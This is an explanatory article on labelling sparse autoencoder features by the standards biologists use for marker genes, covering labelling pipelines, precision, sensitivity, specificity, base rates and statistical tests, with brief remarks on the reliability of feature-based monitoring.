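# Labelling the features of sparse autoencoders by the standards used for marker genes

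## Background: naming features and naming cell clusters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger network into thousands or millions of units called features. Researchers give each feature a short, plain-language label for the human concept it stands for, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Biologists who study single cells do something similar. A computer sorts cells into clusters according to the genes they use, and a person or a program then names each cluster as a type of cell, such as "B cell", based on the genes that distinguish it. In both fields, an algorithm finds the groups without using names, and the naming comes afterwards.

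Biologists have been naming cell clusters for longer than researchers have been naming the features of sparse autoencoders. *A systematic overview of single-cell transcriptomics databases, their use cases, and limitations* (Gondal, Shah and colleagues, 2024) dates the first commercial single-cell platform to 2014. Since then the field has built up tests for choosing names, ways of counting errors, and a fairly long list of known mistakes. Much of this carries over to feature labels, but judging how much requires knowing how each naming procedure works.

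### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activation vector. Interpreting these vectors one neuron at a time has often failed, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions.

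A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each feature, called the feature's activation, $f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ are learned in training. The maximum sets negative values to zero, and most features have an activation of zero on most tokens. A feature is active on a token when its activation is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector by starting from a fixed vector $b$ and adding the direction $d_i$ of each active feature in proportion to its activation: $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$.

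Training adjusts all these weights together so as to make one quantity small on average over a great many tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\;\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\;\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total amount of activation and so is usually smaller when the SAE rebuilds the vector from fewer features. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged.

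An SAE usually has far more features than the activation vector has entries, so many combinations of features would rebuild the same vector equally well, and the sparsity penalty favours combinations with few features. Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE that turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe later designs that achieve sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features per input, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off. These designs change little for labelling, since the output is still a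 long list of features that are mostly zero.

No term in the formula refers to a concept. Low loss means that the SAE rebuilds activation vectors well from few parts. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, showing that a feature has the meaning someone assigns to it requires separate evidence.

SAEs are also no longer the only way to describe a network's internals in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to turn an activation vector directly into a text description and another to turn the description back into a vector. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that single neurons can be described concisely after all. Both approaches still produce text descriptions of a network, so the problem of checking those descriptions remains.

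### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, a researcher first runs the model over a large body of text, records where the feature is active, and ranks the snippets by activation. Someone then reads the highest-ranked snippets, called the feature's top activating examples, and writes down what they share. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the top examples that Templeton and colleagues print include a remark about a huge park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, a comparison of another structure's colour with the bridge's, and a plan to see the bridge before sunset. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fairly obvious label for this feature.

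Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model now usually does the reading. The pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built is a standard example:

1. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and store the activations.
2. For each feature they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which it is active, emphasise the tokens where it is active, and list the strengths.
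3. They show these to a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which writes a short description.

Paulo and colleagues label features at a cost of about $200 per million. One of their features is active on snippets such as "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "The term 'regression' was". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and later mentions a return or reversal. This is a reasonable summary, although a person might have written only "going back". They then score each label by how well it helps another language model tell activating snippets from the rest.

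A feature's label depends heavily on which snippets the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues report that top examples alone tend to give specific labels that describe those examples accurately but miss much of what else the feature responds to. Examples drawn evenly from every level of activation can make the label too broad to mean much. Bricken and colleagues had already warned about relying on top examples for neurons, many of which seem to represent one thing at their highest activations but respond to several things at lower ones. Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

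Top examples are still commonly used. Neuronpedia, a public library of features, offers a labelling method that shows the language model the top activating tokens with a window of 24 tokens around each. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any feature description as a hypothesis and, in their ranking of evidence, count a label as weak if only selected activating examples support it.

### How a cluster of cells gets its name

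Almost every cell in a body carries the same genes, but cell types differ in which genes they use. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, a process called gene expression. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the copies of each gene in thousands of individual cells at once, producing a table with a row for each gene and a column for each cell.

Satija Lab's *Set up the Seurat object*, a tutorial for the widely used analysis package Seurat, works through one such table. It covers 2,700 white blood cells and related blood cells, with 13,714 genes. Most entries are zero. In the first thirty cells, the gene *MS4A1* has a count of zero in twenty-two, a count of one or two in six more, a count of 6 in one and a count of 36 in one. (Seurat's own documentation calls genes "features", a use of the word that has nothing to do with SAEs.)

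The tutorial first drops cells with unusually few detected genes, which may be empty droplets, and cells with unusually many, which may be two cells stuck together. It also drops cells in which over 5% of the counts come from mitochondrial genes, often a sign that the cell was dying. This leaves 2,638 cells. The tutorial then puts all cells on a common scale, keeps the 2,000 genes that vary most from cell to cell, and compresses these into ten summary dimensions.

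The program then clusters the cells by linking each one to its nearest neighbours in the ten-dimensional space and dividing the resulting network into densely linked groups. The analyst chooses the resolution, and higher values give more clusters. At a resolution of 0.5, the tutorial gets nine clusters, which at this point are identified only by the numbers 0 to 8.

To identify cluster 3, the analyst looks for its marker genes. *A comparison of marker gene selection methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Pullin and McCarthy, 2024) defines a marker gene as one that can distinguish between sub-populations of cells. The ideal marker is highly expressed in the cell type of interest and barely or not at all in the others, a stricter requirement than a detectable difference. Seurat finds candidates with a differential expression test, which statistically compares each gene's counts in the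 cluster with its counts in all remaining cells.

The tutorial labels cluster 3 "B", for B cells, based on the marker *MS4A1*, which it plots next to a second gene, *CD79A*, across all nine clusters. Biologists recognise both genes. *MS4A1* codes for CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells, the white blood cells that produce antibodies. *CD79A* codes for part of the receptor that B cells use to detect foreign material. The tutorial names the other eight clusters in the same way, from well-known markers such as *PPBP* for platelets.

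The tutorial calls this matching fortunate, and blood is an easy case. *Cell type annotation*, a chapter in Bioconductor's guide to single-cell analysis, says that getting clusters is fairly straightforward but working out what they represent is difficult, partly because "cell type" has no clear definition that a computer could apply. Annotators also rarely name clusters just once. According to *Filling in the map*, a guide for people who annotate such data, every change to the clustering settings and every new sample can mean naming the clusters again.

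### The two procedures side by side

No published work seems to match these two procedures step by step, so the pairing below is inferred from separate accounts of each.

| Step | Cell clusters | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Cells | Snippets of text |
| Measurements | RNA counts for every gene | Activation vectors inside the model |
| Grouping | An algorithm puts similar cells in one cluster | Each learned feature picks out the snippets on which it is active |
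| Fineness of the grouping | Resolution setting | Number of features in the SAE |
| Evidence for a name | Genes expressed far more in the cluster than elsewhere | What a reader notices in the activating examples |
| Name | Usually a known cell type | Free text |

Whether the parallel in the fourth row holds is an open question. Raising the resolution splits cells into more groups, and many researchers have thought that features likewise split as an SAE grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports more stability than that. Across SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two text-embedding models, many features of the small SAEs also appeared in all the larger ones.

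Features differ from cell clusters in other ways too. A cell belongs to exactly one cluster, while a single token can activate hundreds of features, so the groups of snippets overlap heavily. A cell is also either in a cluster or not, whereas a feature can be weakly or strongly active, which is why the choice of examples matters so much for features.

The most important differences are in the row on evidence. A biologist looking for markers has a complete list of candidates, because the gene-count table gives a count for all 13,714 genes in every cell. No such table exists for concepts, so someone has to judge whether a snippet "is about a bridge", and in the usual pipeline nobody does this until a labeller has thought of bridges.

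The search for marker genes also compares the cluster with the cells outside it, whereas the usual labelling step for features has no comparison group. The top examples for the Golden Gate Bridge feature mention a bridge, which is also a landmark, a tourist sight and something in San Francisco. To choose among those descriptions, a labeller needs to check whether the feature is active on other snippets, such as ones about San Francisco that don't mention a bridge. A labeller who sees only activating examples has to guess, using a general sense of what is common in text, though the guess is easy for a famous bridge.

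### What a wrong name costs

Christidis, Ghazi and colleagues (2026) write in *scDiagnostics* that virtually all later analysis depends on cell-type labels, and that an error in them can spread through the pipeline and lead to a wrong biological conclusion. Suppose the cells in cluster 3 were really T cells, another kind of white blood cell. A study comparing "B cells" in patients and healthy people would then report changes in T cells as changes in B cells, even if every calculation in it were correct.

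Real cases are usually subtler. Christidis and colleagues used a standard tool to assign cell types to blood cells from 100 people with COVID-19, based on labelled cells from 24 healthy donors. Some of the cells it labelled as ordinary monocytes, a type of white blood cell, were in a distinct state, with strong activity in genes that respond to viral infection. Grouping them with the other monocytes made the change in those genes look smaller than it was in the affected cells. *Single-Cell and Spatial Omics Technologies in Rice Abiotic Stress Biology* (2026) notes that most marker genes in rice research come from a small number of reference studies, so a mistake in one of them can spread unnoticed to many later papers.

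When a feature is mislabelled, later work inherits an error about what the model represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that responds to words like "category", "samples" and "accurately". The feature is highly active on an algebra step (subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation) and on a passage that plans how to answer a question, so "step-by-step reasoning" would be a natural label. But it is just as active on plain descriptions of objects or artwork that use those words. A researcher who trusted the label would mistake the model's response to technical descriptions for reasoning.

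A label can also miss the pattern because it is based on the wrong tokens. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature from a transcoder (a close relative of the SAE) that an older method had labelled "citation numbers". In the top examples, the token right after the activation peak was always the number 8. A newer method, which also uses the following token, labels the feature "say 8".

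Mistakes like these matter more because people find features through their labels. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and similar units by the meaning of their labels, so a search can return mislabelled features and miss relevant ones. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a particular feature as a possible use of the method, and Templeton and colleagues report features related to deception and to dangerous content. A monitor that relied on a mislabelled "deception" feature would flag harmless text and could miss actual deception.

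Broader arguments about language models also rely on feature labels. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), which asks what SAE features imply about how language models handle meaning, uses a random sample of machine-written labels to see what features typically respond to. In a separate example, it examines the top activations behind one label and finds that the label may be partly inaccurate.

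## Sensitivity, specificity and precision of a feature label

A feature labelled "watermelons" may be active on text unrelated to watermelons, or inactive on text about them. Biologists count both kinds of error for marker genes, and their measures also work for features. The names of the measures can be confusing, though, because there are two ways to match features with the biology, and a word like "sensitivity" means something different in each.

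### Feature as cluster, feature as gene

One way to draw the comparison, used so far, is to treat the feature as a cluster, its activating snippets as the cells, and properties of the text, such as mentioning a fruit, as the genes. The labeller starts with the group of snippets and looks for a property that marks it.

The other way is to treat the feature as a gene, the concept as a cell type, and the snippets with the concept as cells of that type. The researcher starts with a concept and looks for a feature that is active on snippets with that concept and on few others.

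A blog post titled *contrastive feature search* calls these approaches "feature-first" and "concept-first". Ordinary automated labelling is feature-first. The post's concept-first example comes from work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. To find features for DNA that codes for proteins, the researchers averaged each of the 32,768 features' activations over the coding parts of a long stretch of DNA. They then subtracted each feature's average over the non-coding parts and kept the ten or so features with the largest difference. Without the subtraction, the list could fill up with features active throughout the sample, such as features for bacterial DNA in a sample from *E. coli*.

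The published work closest to the marker-gene comparison uses SAEs trained on models of cells, where the genes and cell types are real. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) treats a feature as a cluster. It compares cells in the top 5% of the feature's activation with cells in the bottom 5% and lists the genes whose expression differs. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) treats a feature as a gene and tests whether it is unusually active in any of 56 known cell types.

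The standard measures mean different things depending on whether a feature is treated as the gene or as the cluster. A marker gene's sensitivity is the share of cells in the target group that express it. If the feature is the gene, sensitivity is the share of the concept's snippets on which the feature is active. If the feature is the cluster, sensitivity is the share of the feature's activating snippets that have the concept, which most people would call the feature's precision.

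| Measure of a marker gene | If the feature is the gene | If the feature is the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of target cells that express the gene | Sensitivity of the feature | Precision of the feature |
| Precision: share of cells expressing the gene that are target cells | Precision of the feature | Sensitivity of the feature |
| Specificity: share of other cells that do not express the gene | Specificity of the feature | Share of inactive snippets that lack the concept |

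An author who reports a label's "sensitivity" therefore has to say which one they mean. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) scores several labels for a hypothetical neuron that is active only on pets. Its "recall" (another word for sensitivity) is the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit the label, and its "precision" is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron is active. These definitions swap the usual meanings of recall and precision for a feature that detects a concept.

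The pets example also shows why a label needs both measures, since a label that is too broad lowers sensitivity and one that is too narrow lowers precision. The label "animals" has perfect precision, because every input that activates the neuron is an animal, but its sensitivity is low because the neuron ignores wolves and whales. The label "dogs" has perfect sensitivity but lower precision, because the neuron is also active on cats. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* favours intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either. Only "pets" gets a perfect score. The score is also the same whichever way round the analogy goes.

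An overly broad label is only one possible cause of low sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that the label may be inaccurate, or the feature may fail to activate on relevant text. They add that activating examples show only where a feature is active, so nobody can tell from them whether a "harmful requests" feature is active on all harmful requests.

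### Counting errors for two features

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 snippets contain a concept, and a researcher has two candidate features for it. Feature A is active on 800 snippets, 600 of which contain the concept. Feature B is active on 10,000 snippets, 900 of which contain the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A active | 600 | 200 | 800 |
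| Feature A inactive | 400 | 998,800 | 999,200 |
| Feature B active | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Feature B inactive | 100 | 989,900 | 990,000 |

Each feature has a two-by-two table with four counts. True positives (TP) are snippets with the concept on which the feature is active, and false negatives (FN) are those on which it is inactive. Among snippets without the concept, false positives (FP) are those on which the feature is active, and true negatives (TN) are the rest. The three measures are ratios of these counts:

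| Measure | Formula | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 9% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.98% | 99.1% |

Feature B detects many more of the snippets with the concept, but 91% of the snippets that activate it are about something else, and its specificity barely reflects this.

### Why specificity says little about rare concepts

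Specificity is high for almost any sparse feature, because the feature is inactive on most text and most text lacks the concept. A feature active on 1,000 random snippets would have a specificity of 99.9%, higher than Feature B's, even though only about one of those snippets would contain the concept. A feature that was never active would have a specificity of 100%.

How much a given specificity is worth depends on the base rate, meaning how common the concept is in the data. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $p$ the base rate, then

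$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

The numerator is the share of all snippets that are true positives, and the denominator adds the share that are false positives. In the example, $p$ is 0.001. Feature B is active on only 0.91% of the snippets without the concept, but there are 999,000 of those, so the 9,100 false positives far outnumber the 900 true positives. If 100,000 of the million snippets contained the concept, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 92%. If half the snippets in a test set contained it, precision would be 99%. A precision figure therefore applies only to text with a similar base rate, and a researcher who tests a label on a balanced set of examples can get a much higher precision than the label would have in ordinary text.

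The same problem affects some ways of searching for features. If activations were either 0 or 1, the difference in averages that the Evo 2 search uses would equal the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.60 for Feature A and 0.89 for Feature B. The search would therefore rank B first. This does little harm for coding DNA, which makes up most of a bacterial genome, but it would do harm for a concept found in one snippet in a thousand. *contrastive feature search* recommends checking the results with an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and would rank A well above B.

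Enrichment tests, which check whether a concept is more common among a feature's active cases than expected by chance, don't solve this either. By chance, about 10 of the 10,000 snippets that activate Feature B would contain the concept. In fact 900 do, so B would pass easily. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* finds that 2,028 of 2,048 features in one layer of scGPT, a model trained on single-cell data, are enriched for at least one cell type. This shows that the features carry information about cell types, but a feature could be enriched for B cells and still be active mostly on other cells.

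Some marker databases set minimums for the rates themselves. *GreenCells*, a plant-cell database, counts a gene as a high-confidence marker if more than 25% of the cells in the cluster express it and this share is more than 2.5 times the share outside the cluster. Feature A would pass this rule under either version of the analogy, but whether Feature B passes depends on the version. If the feature corresponds to the gene, Feature B passes, because it is active on 90% of the snippets with the concept and 0.9% of the others. If the feature corresponds to the cluster, it fails, because only 9% of its activating snippets have the concept.

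### Thresholds and the F-beta score

These counts treat a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero, but a researcher can set a higher threshold. Raising the threshold may remove true positives but never adds any, so sensitivity falls or stays the same. It may also remove false positives, so specificity rises or stays the same. Precision usually rises too, if strong activations occur on snippets with the concept more often than weak ones do. Suppose Feature B has an activation above 5 on 1,000 snippets, 700 of which have the concept. With a threshold of 5, its sensitivity and precision would both be 70%, which would make it a better detector than Feature A for many purposes.

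Feature A's activation is exactly zero on the 400 snippets it misses and on 998,800 snippets without the concept, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

Biologists face the same choice with gene expression. In *Discovery of optimal cell type classification marker genes*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe how their program, NS-Forest, sets the cut-off. The first public version used the gene's median expression in the target cell type, which left about half of the target cells at or below the cut-off. Later versions use, for each gene, the cut-off that best separates the target cells from the rest. For features, this would mean publishing a threshold with each label, for example "Golden Gate Bridge, when the activation is above 5".

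To compare candidates with a single number, NS-Forest uses the F-beta score, a weighted average of precision and sensitivity (in the harmonic form, which stays low if either one is low):

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot \text{precision}\cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\beta^2\cdot \text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

In the second form, a false negative counts $\beta^2$ times as much as a false positive. The two count equally when $\beta = 1$ (the F1 score). A false negative counts a quarter as much as a false positive when $\beta = 0.5$, and four times as much when $\beta = 2$.

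| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| $F_{0.5}$ | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| $F_1$ | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| $F_2$ | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Feature B scores higher than Feature A only when $\beta$ is above about 4.2. Swapping the two versions of the analogy also requires replacing $\beta$ with $1/\beta$, or the score will weight the wrong error more heavily.

NS-Forest sets $\beta$ to 0.5 because of dropout, a technical fault in which sequencing fails to detect RNA that was present in the cell. Many apparent misses are therefore measurement errors, so it makes sense to give them less weight. SAEs compute every activation exactly, so someone scoring feature labels needs a different reason for choosing 0.5.

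Liu and colleagues also show that lists of marker genes can look about equally good on precision alone, yet differ widely in sensitivity. They scored five published or computed lists on a lung atlas of about half a million cells. For the 13 cell types that all five lists covered, median precision was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every list. Median sensitivity ranged from 0.58 for NS-Forest's own markers down to 0.054 for a list that experts had compiled from the literature. Some of this gap may come from NS-Forest's scoring method, which requires a cell to pass the cut-off for every marker, a harder test for longer lists. NS-Forest also picked its markers to maximise the F-beta score on this same atlas, which accounts for part of its lead.

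### "Specificity" in Anthropic's papers

Two early Anthropic papers on SAEs used "specificity" to mean precision. Bricken and colleagues explain that a feature is specific to a context if the context is usually present when the feature is on, and they use "sensitivity" in its ordinary sense. They focused mostly on specificity to rule out features that, like many neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Precision suits that purpose because a feature that responded equally to Arabic text and web requests would have low precision for either label, however sensitive it was.

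The main example in "Towards Monosemanticity" was a feature for Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The feature's specificity in the standard sense was therefore at least 99.97%, but its precision, the 81%, is much more informative. Precision was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

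Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the program's output, measured over 40 million tokens. Both kinds of error lower the correlation, so it can't show which is larger. When a feature is either on or off and the concept is rare, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity. That is about 0.67 for Feature A, and it would be the same for a feature with a precision of 60% and a sensitivity of 75%.

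The Arabic feature's misses followed a pattern. Among the examples checked, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. When the model split a character into several tokens, the main feature was active only on the last one, and a different feature covered the first.

Some apparent errors come from the program that checks for the concept. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, and their program for recognising DNA missed strings containing spaces or punctuation, although the feature activated on them. A two-by-two table would count those correct activations as false positives.

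No simple program could check more abstract features, such as one for popular tourist attractions, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 to 3. A grade of 0 meant that the label was irrelevant to the text, 1 and 2 meant increasingly close but still loose matches, and 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the text that activated the feature. Strong activations got high grades and weak ones got lower grades, though the team had picked the four features because they were easy to interpret.

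Scaling Monosemanticity offers several explanations for weak activations that don't fit a feature's label. The model may use weak activations for low confidence, or for related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks in the case of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. One feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Through-holes have some connection with tunnels, but a reader would not guess it from the label.

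The grades don't measure sensitivity, because the graders saw only text on which a feature was active. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they ran the model on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each one. Tian and colleagues later developed a way to measure sensitivity for thousands of features, and found many that seemed interpretable but had poor sensitivity.

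A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Its author estimates from the published graph that the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates strongly enough to be clearly about the bridge in less than 10% of the cases where it is active, and that the typical active case is irrelevant to the bridge. The author compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post also proposes searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and checking how often the feature is active on it. The post calls this a test of specificity, but it would measure sensitivity.

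Templeton and colleagues had argued that very weak activations are not especially meaningful and that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting weak activations to zero could improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse. Their argument and the objection can both be right about the same feature. Suppose Feature B has an average activation of 10 on its 900 true positives and 0.5 on its 9,100 false positives. Then only 9% of its active snippets have the concept, but those snippets account for 66% of its total activation. The 9% matters to someone who treats any activation as a sign of the concept, and the 66% to someone who wants to know what the feature mostly contributes to the model's output. Readers given a label without a threshold may well treat any activation as a sign of the concept, so the objection seems fair on this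 point.

### Which error matters for which use

For monitoring, the choice of feature depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the concept is a request for help with a crime and someone reviews every flagged snippet. If they use Feature B instead of Feature A, they catch 300 more cases but review 8,900 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra case. This is worth it if missing a case is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. Feature B could also be a quick first filter, reducing the number of snippets that need a slower, more accurate check from 1,000,000 to 10,000. It would be a bad trigger for automatic actions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature is active too often. The feature is active on many things other than code errors, so there would be too many false alarms, and a higher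 threshold would miss some real errors.

People also use features to explore large collections of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses them to retrieve documents with a given property, to group documents by chosen concepts, and to study how the behaviour of OpenAI's models has changed. Someone looking for a few good examples of a concept needs high precision among the strongest activations but can tolerate missing many other examples.

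Comparing how common a concept is in two collections is harder. Suppose 2,000 snippets in a second million contain the concept, twice as many as in the first. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the number of snippets that activate Feature A rises from 800 to about 1,400, or 75%. For Feature B, it rises from 10,000 to about 10,900, or 9%. Feature B is more sensitive, but its false positives would nearly hide the change. Misses distort the comparison less than false positives if the feature misses the same share of the concept's snippets in both collections, but that share may differ when the collections differ in style or language.

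In circuit analysis, researchers trace which features contributed to a particular output and read the chain of labels as an explanation. A 2026 forum post, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, compares labels to variable names in code. A reader who sees an active feature labelled "Texas" needs to know the label's precision, which is the probability that the text concerns Texas. Precision should be measured on activations of about the same strength as the one observed, since for the Arabic feature it ranged from 25% to 98% across activation strengths. Weak activations still matter. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that if a later feature combines the Golden Gate Bridge feature with one for positive sentiment, someone who understands only the bridge feature's strong activations can't explain what happens when they are weak.

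In circuit analysis, if a "Texas" feature misses 40% of the text about Texas, its absence from a chain is poor evidence that the model did not use the concept. Low sensitivity also limits how far a result generalises. Tian and colleagues explain that studying a highly sensitive "harmful requests" feature can show how the model processes harmful requests in general, while studying one with poor sensitivity mainly shows how the model handles the requests that activate the feature.

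### Where the comparison with genes breaks down

Because features overlap and clusters usually don't, one concept can be an accurate label for several features, and one feature may be active on examples of the concept that another misses, as with the Arabic prefix. The sensitivity of a single feature can therefore be misleadingly low if the question is whether the model represents a concept at all. For that question, it makes more sense to count a snippet as a hit if any feature in a group is active, which can raise sensitivity but also adds false positives. NS-Forest instead requires all the markers in a combination, which tends to raise precision and lower sensitivity.

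Overlap is a smaller problem if a feature is compared to a gene, since marker genes overlap too. A participant in *Single cell cluster naming*, an online discussion among researchers, notes that many cell types share markers and that separate clusters simplify what may be a continuum of cell states. In *PanglaoDB*, Franzén, Gan and Björkegren (2019) compiled 6,631 marker genes for 155 cell types and allowed a gene to mark more than one type. Dropping the shared genes would have made their method miss more cell types, so they gave each gene a weight between 1 and 2, with the lowest weights for the genes that mark the most types. A similar weighting might help when several partly relevant features bear on one concept, but it would need a list of the concepts each feature marks.

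Feature activation and gene expression are both graded, but measures that use the amount of expression don't always transfer well to features. Liu and colleagues define the On-Target Fraction as a gene's median expression in the target cell type divided by the sum of its medians across all types. It reaches 1 when the gene is active in more than half of the target cells and in fewer than half of the cells of every other type. Feature B, which is active on 90% of the concept's snippets, could also score 1 if its 9,100 false positives were spread thinly over many other concepts, because its median activation for each of those would be zero. The measure works much better for a few dozen cell types of reasonable size than for thousands of rare concepts.

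Researchers have no complete list of concepts, which limits what they can rule out. *GeneMarkeR*, a database that combines 25 analyses of marker genes, started from 21,012 genes and similar units. It classed 2,464 as specific to one or two cell types, 7,283 as non-markers and 10,465 as undecided because the data were too sparse. Researchers can use it to learn that a gene is not a marker, or that its status is undecided, because every gene is on the list.

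A concept-first search has a similar advantage, because an SAE has a fixed number of features. A researcher can test every feature against a concept such as "written in Arabic script" and report that none reaches, say, 50% precision and 50% sensitivity. In a feature-first search, the candidates are all the concepts someone might think of. A label with 75% precision may be the best available, or there may be a better one that neither the researcher nor the labelling model has tried.

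## Choosing a label by a differential expression test

Several labels can fit the same feature fairly well, so a labeller needs a way to choose among them. Biologists have this problem with every cluster, because thousands of genes could be markers. They usually run a differential expression test on each gene, rank the genes by the result, and look at the top ten or twenty. Researchers already search for features in a similar way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports that they commonly rank features by correlation, by the difference in average activation, or by a separate test for each feature.

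### Three common tests

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also known as the Mann–Whitney test, compares two groups of numbers using only their order. Suppose a feature has activations of 5, 4 and 0 on three snippets with a concept, and 3, 0, 0 and 0 on four snippets without it. Matching each snippet in the first group with each one in the second makes 12 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the snippet with the concept has the higher activation, 0.5 if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. The snippets with activations of 5 and 4 score 4 each, because they are higher in all four of their pairs. The snippet with an activation of 0 scores 1.5 from its three ties. The total is 9.5 out of 12, or 0.79.

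Statisticians call this share the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a random snippet with the concept has a higher activation than a random snippet without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

The test's name comes from a second way to get the same number, which is to rank all seven activations from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the concept group. The four zeros share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average, 2.5, and the 3, 4 and 5 get ranks 5, 6 and 7. The concept group's ranks add up to 7 + 6 + 2.5 = 15.5. Subtracting 6, the lowest total that three ranks can have, leaves 9.5 again. If the concept had nothing to do with the activations, every set of three snippets would be equally likely to be the concept group. Of the 35 possible sets, 5 give at least 9.5 wins, so the one-sided p-value is 5/35, or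 about 0.14, and these seven snippets are too few to rule out chance.

The t-test compares averages instead. It divides the difference between the two group means by an estimate of how much that difference would vary from sample to sample:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance within a group and $n$ is the number of values in it. This is Welch's version, which lets the groups have different variances, while Student's version assumes they are equal. In the example, the means are 3 and 0.75, and $t$ is 1.32. If the highest activation were 500 instead of 5, the gap between the means would be far larger, but $t$ would fall to 1.01 because the variance would grow too. The rank-sum result would stay the same.

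Logistic regression, the third common choice, treats whether a cell belongs to the cluster as the outcome. For each gene, it fits $P(\text{in cluster}) = 1/(1+e^{-(a+bx)})$, where $x$ is the gene's expression in a cell, and tests whether the slope $b$ differs from zero.

### What zeros do to the AUC

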